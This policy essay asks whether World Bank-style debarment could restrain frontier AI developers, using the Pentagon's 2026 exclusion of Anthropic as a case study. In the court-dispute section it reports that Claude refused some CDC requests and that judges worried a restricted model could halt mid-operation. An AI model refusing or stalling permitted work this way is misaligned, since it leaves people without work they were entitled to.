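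**Safety certificates** would give a body the widest reach without requiring it to own anything, because a company would need one to sell its models in any country that required it. Aviation works in a roughly similar way, since a plane cannot fly passengers between countries without a valid certificate of airworthiness. The body could set conditions and obtain the company's consent when the company applied for a certificate.

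The body could refuse to certify a new model without much harm to others, because nobody would depend on it yet. Withdrawing a certificate from a model already in use would hurt customers much more, because they would have to replace it at short notice. A sensible rule might bar the company from releasing new models but let customers keep using existing ones, unless those were dangerous.

The larger difficulty is that every government would have to make the certificate a legal requirement and enforce it. Unlike the World Bank, which can withhold its money, a certification body would have no leverage over a government that let an uncertified model onto its market. Trager and colleagues propose an import ban to put pressure on such governments.

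**Threat and incident information** includes warnings about attackers, newly discovered ways of misusing a model, and accidents at other companies. A body could easily stop sending this information to a company, but that would be a bad penalty. If the company missed a warning that thieves were targeting AI developers, the thieves might steal its model and use it against people everywhere. The company would also have less reason to report its own incidents, so the remaining members would learn less. A body might reasonably withhold sensitive details from a company that had leaked them, but that would be more a precaution than a punishment.

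**Public contracts** are the closest match to what the World Bank withholds. Governments buy a lot of AI, and each already decides whom to buy from. If they agreed to enforce each other's exclusions, as the five development banks do, a developer that misbehaved in one country could lose government customers in many. Nobody has tried this with AI developers. But in 2026 one government tried to exclude an American developer from its own contracts, and the attempt shows how hard it can be to limit an exclusion's effects.

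### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The developer was Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts and how the relationship broke down.

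In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not safe for either use, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke a law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Making both threats was odd, since a company dangerous enough to exclude is not one the government would normally force to supply it. The court later treated this as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage.

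Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump and Hegseth each announced measures on social media, and formal designations under two laws followed. The courts treated them differently:

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive | All federal agencies had to stop using its products | District court blocked it |
| Hegseth's directive | Military contractors could do no business with it at all | District court blocked it |
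| Designation under a procurement law, section 3252 | Excluded it from supplying national security systems | District court struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Excluded it from Defense Department purchases that the law covers | Appeals court upheld it |

The president's directive was the broadest use of the government's own buying power, but Hegseth's went further by restricting dealings between private businesses. Under his directive, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to run its payroll. The World Bank has never claimed a comparable power over business that it does not finance.

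### Who else was hurt

The district court provisionally blocked the measures on March 26, so they applied in full for only about four weeks. In that time, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products that already contained Anthropic's technology.

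Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is the company's own estimate, made for a lawsuit, but harm to other firms is plausible because AI models are harder to replace than most things governments buy. A road agency can hire a different builder for its next road without changing the roads it already has. A contractor that has built Claude into its software may have to rewrite and retest that software before it can deliver anything. The government had just called Claude a threat to national security, but it faced the same problem and gave itself six months to stop using the product.

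### How the two courts disagreed

On August 27 Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes her order as a permanent bar on enforcing the measures. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she found that the government had gone much further in order to punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that the government should have heard the company before acting.

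The law behind the designation, section 3252, does not give companies the hearing rights that American contractors normally have before debarment. Lin supposed that Congress left them out because it had foreign enemies in mind. The law does require the secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The department conceded making procedural errors. It gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum written three days after the public announcements. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the memorandum emailed the company about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here."

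A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also rejected the due process claim and thought the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable.

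Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see how the department uses it. This counts against part of the reasoning. But a model can refuse a request without the company's involvement, and in 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The department's worry about reliability was therefore legitimate. It was a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to treat the seller as a potential saboteur.

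Much of the appeal concerned the definition of a supply chain risk. The 2018 law refers to acts that "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that all of this implied bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control, so it did not consider Anthropic's motive, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that this reading makes a contractor a risk for openly enforcing contract restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

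According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

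### What other governments would have had to enforce

Suppose a group of governments had already agreed to enforce each other's exclusions of AI developers on the development banks' terms. Hegseth's decision would have met some of those terms, since it was public, had no end date, and was the department's own finding. But a dispute over how a customer may use a product is not one of the banks' four shared offenses, and the procedure would have fallen short of the minimum standards they share. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation during a negotiation and then imposed it himself. The company had 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion took effect immediately.

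Under those terms, the other governments could have kept buying Claude. A looser agreement, with an offense as broad as "supply chain risk" and no common rules of procedure, would have required them to stop, even though two American courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. A narrow list of offenses would avoid that, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as an offense by an AI developer. The development banks had an easier task when they defined their four offenses in 2006, because nearly every country already had laws against fraud and bribery.

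## Would exclusion work against the leading AI developers?

Debarment puts real pressure on a firm when five conditions hold. The firm needs what the World Bank withholds, cannot get it elsewhere, and has agreed to an audit. The Bank can show that the firm broke a clear rule, and can exclude it before it does more harm. All five may hold for a road builder that depends on development contracts. Anthropic is a useful test of whether they would hold for a frontier AI developer, because it disclosed its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

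### What a shared pool would be worth

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Compute was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

But it does not need an international body's compute. Suppose such a body gave away $1 billion of computing time a year, and a developer with Anthropic's finances received a tenth of it. Suppose also that a small firm with revenue of $8 million a year got all its computing time from the same pool. As in the earlier cost model, both face a 10 percent chance of being caught and excluded for three years, and each would have to buy the computing time it lost.

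| | Developer with Anthropic's finances | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of compute used per year | $22.4 billion | $5 million |
| Share from the pool | 0.4% | 100% |
| Cost of replacing three years of pool time | $300 million | $15 million |
| Expected cost | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected cost as a share of a year's revenue | Under 0.1% | 19% |

The developer's yearly figures are four times Anthropic's second-quarter figures, which probably understates them because the company is growing. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November share offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That would fund the entire pool for 81 years.

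Even a small gain could make breaking a rule worthwhile for a developer this size. If releasing a model early added 1 percent to one quarter's revenue, the developer would keep about $60 million after compute costs, twice the expected cost of exclusion. A 5 percent gain would match the full $300 million cost, so even certain detection would barely deter it. If the small firm were excluded, it probably couldn't find $5 million a year for compute and might have to close. The threat would therefore deter the small firm, but a body set up to control frontier AI has much less reason to worry about small firms.

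A much bigger pool could change this. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The builder in the cost model got 60 percent of its revenue from development banks. To make Anthropic as dependent, the pool would have to supply Anthropic alone with about $42 billion of compute in that year, or about two and a half times the value of all contracts under World Bank investment projects in fiscal 2023.

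Anthropic's existing suppliers have more leverage. Anthropic has committed to paying Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Forlini also reports deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. But Anthropic has built software that moves its work between chips from four makers, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier, and it has begun leasing its own data centers. Losing Google or Amazon would hurt Anthropic badly, but it could probably survive. The second condition is therefore not met unless the suppliers act together.

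The cost model also includes losses elsewhere, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic provides some evidence of their size. In March 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. By September the company was blaming the designation for billions of dollars in lost business, Defense News reported. Amodei had a reason to understate the losses because he was reassuring customers, while the company later had a reason to overstate them because it was suing the government. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares two months after an appeals court upheld one of the designations. They might have paid more without the dispute, but exclusion by a very large customer did not cut Anthropic off from capital.

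### What an auditor could see and publish

Anthropic has already given METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

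METR had seen that evidence, so the redactions limited what it could publish more than what it could learn. An AI body with similar access could probably decide a case, but it would struggle to give reasons as full as the Sanctions Board's. A cloud provider or government asked to enforce the decision would have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also hard to dismiss, since a body worried about a race between developers would not want to publish research tips that other developers could use.

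The larger problem is that a company can turn down a voluntary audit. An AI body would need to offer companies something they want as much as bidders want World Bank contracts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments let companies accumulate the latest chips and large amounts of compute only if they submit to oversight. That would secure consent from the leading developers, but governments would have to impose the condition.

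### Rules that an outsider could check

An investigator can expose a forged certificate by phoning its supposed issuer, but there is no equivalent test for whether a model was too dangerous to build. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If an AI body had to show that a model was more likely than not unsafe, honest experts might disagree about whether it had, even after seeing all the evidence.

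Rules about what a company did would be easier to enforce than rules about how dangerous its model is. Records can often show whether a developer reported a large training run or gave evaluators its true test results.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined whether existing national bans could form the basis of an international agreement on forbidden uses of AI, and concluded that they largely could not. Most of the jurisdictions rely on either absolute or conditional bans, so conduct that one forbids outright may be legal in another if the developer takes certain precautions. Enforcement is also weak. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. The survey does not cover the United States and China, which have the most powerful developers.

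### How far AI moves during one appeal

A contested World Bank case takes about 10 months from appeal to decision, after an investigation that may have lasted years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete with 50% success. On mostly software tasks, time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach about 27 hours.

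If that continued, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold during an appeal, to roughly 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. If the firm took its full time to appeal, 13 months would pass between the notice and the decision, and the time horizon would grow about twelvefold. These are extrapolations, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work. But by the time judges ruled on a model, its developer would probably have replaced it, perhaps more than once.

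The harm may also be harder to undo. A borrower can replace a builder that won a road contract with forged papers, and try to recover the money. But excluding a developer that released a dangerous model for anyone to download would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The World Bank's penalties would also be too long. Its three-year starting point would cover ten doublings at the current pace, or about a thousandfold increase. A frontier developer without new compute for that long would have little hope of catching up, so a temporary exclusion would work like a permanent one. Penalties for frontier developers would probably have to last weeks or months.

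### Suspending before the hearing

The World Bank deals with slow cases by suspending firms before it reaches a decision. An AI body could likewise deny a developer new compute or bar it from releasing new models once an official had found the evidence sufficient. This would answer much of the objection that exclusion is too slow, though suspension could not recall a model that was already public.

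It would also be very hard on an innocent developer. The consultant on the Afghan contract was suspended for two years and nine months before the Sanctions Board cleared it. A consultant or builder can return to much the same market, but a developer suspended for ten months would find its rivals nearly three doublings ahead. It might also have lost customers, since Amodei has said that a shortage of computing capacity could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. An accuser could therefore do decisive damage with a weak case, and might not be acting in good faith. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's measures called them "unlawful retaliation".

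In the Pentagon dispute, one of the two laws gave Anthropic 60 days from the notice to ask a court for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both of its challenges on March 9. One court provisionally blocked most of the measures 17 days later, but the designation under one of the laws stayed in force, as A&O Shearman explained to contractors. The appeals court ruled on that designation 200 days after the filing.

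Judges can review a suspension within weeks, even if the full case takes much longer. An AI body could require a judge to confirm any suspension within about two weeks, limit it to the model or conduct at issue, and end it after 90 days. An innocent developer would then lose less than one doubling. But the body would have to finish the case within those 90 days, and the Sanctions Board takes almost six months on average just to stop accepting new material.

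### Getting suppliers to act together

Exclusion could hurt a frontier developer if its suppliers enforced it jointly, as the development banks do. Cloud providers could already enforce it by suspending the developer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, classes account suspension as "currently deployable".

Under an agreement modeled on cross-debarment, an international body would decide the case and publish the developer's name on a list. Cloud providers would then refuse the developer new capacity, chip makers would refuse its orders, and governments would apply the list to export licenses and their own purchases, all without reconsidering whether the developer was guilty.

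The suppliers would first need new contract terms, because a supplier that cut off a customer without the contractual right to do so might have to pay damages. They would also need a reason to comply. Sean notes that Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Google would therefore risk up to $121.3 billion by enforcing a long exclusion. By contrast, a World Bank borrower that rejects a debarred builder can usually hire another one and keep its loan.

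Exclusion is harder to apply to chips that a developer already has. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new cryptographic license, and chips that permanently disable themselves if someone tampers with them. Such designs are still largely theoretical, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Licensing would presumably also create a new danger, since anyone who took over the system could shut down data centers that hospitals and banks rely on.

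The participants would also have to agree on what counts as an offense. No such list exists. The one below is only an illustration, limited to conduct that investigators could check against records:

| Possible offense | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Giving evaluators false test results | The developer's own test logs |
| Obstruction | Refusing an agreed audit or deleting records | Correspondence with the auditor |
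| Concealment | Not reporting a training run above an agreed size | Cloud bills and electricity use |
| Breach of a hold | Releasing a model before a required review ends | The release date |

An AI body would have to include obstruction in its list of sanctionable offences from the start, though the development banks left it out of their agreement. A developer would be especially tempted to refuse an audit because the most important evidence is on its own computers.

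### The antitrust problem

The World Bank does not build roads, so it gains no business by excluding a road builder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, sell AI models as well as computing capacity. They are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. If they agreed to refuse Anthropic capacity, the agreement would look like a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another firm. American antitrust law often forbids such boycotts.

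*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a related problem facing developers that want to cooperate on safety. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold could raise concerns that the developers are restricting output, and exchanging technical details could reveal commercially sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage useful cooperation. Felstead suggests legislation and official guidance to create safe harbors, which are kinds of cooperation that developers can undertake without that fear.

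A safe harbor for joint testing would not obviously cover a joint refusal to supply a named rival, which does far more damage to competition. It would be safer for governments to require suppliers to follow an outside body's list, with no choice about whom to exclude. That would protect suppliers from lawsuits and protect the developer from suppliers that would welcome its exclusion, but it would make the system dependent on governments.

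### What the home government would do

The US government matters most because Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD are all American. If an international body listed an American developer, the US government could probably make the sanction ineffective by telling these companies to ignore it.

A leading AI developer's home government might well protect it from exclusion. Canada lost little when the World Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin, but a government may see a frontier developer as a source of military and economic power, as the Pentagon's threat to force Anthropic to supply its model suggests. A government that considers a developer's product worth seizing is unlikely to let foreigners cut off the company's chips, though it may punish the developer for its own reasons. A Chinese developer could presumably expect similar protection from Beijing, and American export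 controls already deny it some of the chips that an AI body might threaten to withhold.

In practice, an AI body would need the home state's permission to exclude any developer big enough to worry about, which undermines the main attraction of the World Bank's system.

### Keeping an excluded firm informed

Cutting an excluded developer off from security warnings would endanger the public, and cutting it off from some shared compute might too. Felstead argues that pooling compute for safety work would speed up testing, help smaller developers, and make them less likely to neglect safety when money is short. A small firm that lost this compute might keep selling its model but test it less.

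An AI body could separate the two kinds of benefit by stopping an excluded firm from using the pool to train new models, but still letting it run safety tests and report incidents. This would weaken the penalty a little and leave the body in some contact with a firm it had reason to distrust.

### The case for copying the Bank

The model's best feature is that developers would consent to audits and penalties as a condition of something they had asked for. Governments would not have to give an international body power over their territory or officials. This makes the model easier to set up than a treaty covering all AI development.

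The penalties can also fit the offense. A body could reprimand a developer for a late report, let it keep its access on conditions after a more serious lapse, and exclude it only for deception. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should have to release small versions of their models for research, suggests similar penalties, including fines scaled to a model's impact, temporary bans on new releases, and public notices of non-compliance. Lifting an exclusion once the developer met set conditions would give it a reason to reform, and Mayer Brown describes a growing emphasis on rehabilitation at the Bank. A developer that had misled evaluators might regain access once independent staff were running its tests.

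Developers might even want such a system if it bound their rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Such a developer would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone, but it may be willing to accept a penalty that its competitors also face. This supports an agreement that covers every frontier developer. Access to a small compute pool would not persuade them to join one, because they can all do without it.

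For now, debarment suits smaller firms much better than the leading developers. Public computing centers could add audit rights and a short list of offenses to their terms of access without waiting for a treaty. That would be worth doing if small firms could build dangerous systems, which becomes more likely as the cost of training a given model falls.

### The case against

The threat of exclusion is either too weak or too drastic. Losing a tenth of a $1 billion pool would cost Anthropic less than it spends on compute in two days. Losing all its suppliers could destroy the company, along with products that its customers rely on. A body with only these two options would probably use the first without effect and hesitate to use the second, even against a developer that deserved it. The body could instead cut off part of a developer's new computing capacity, but this would need the same cooperation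 from suppliers and governments as a total cutoff.

Exclusion would also serve a different purpose for an AI body than it does for the Bank. The Bank debars dishonest firms to protect its own money, and debarment does that. An AI body would want to protect the public from dangerous systems, and an excluded developer with its own chips could keep building them. The developer would also have less reason to admit auditors when inspection was most needed.

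A national regulator or court can forbid the dangerous act itself. In November 2026, California nonprofits sued five groups of AI developers, asking a court to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems, EconoTimes reported. The suit may fail, and an American court has limited power over a developer in China. But if the nonprofits won, the defendants could not escape the order by buying compute from another supplier.
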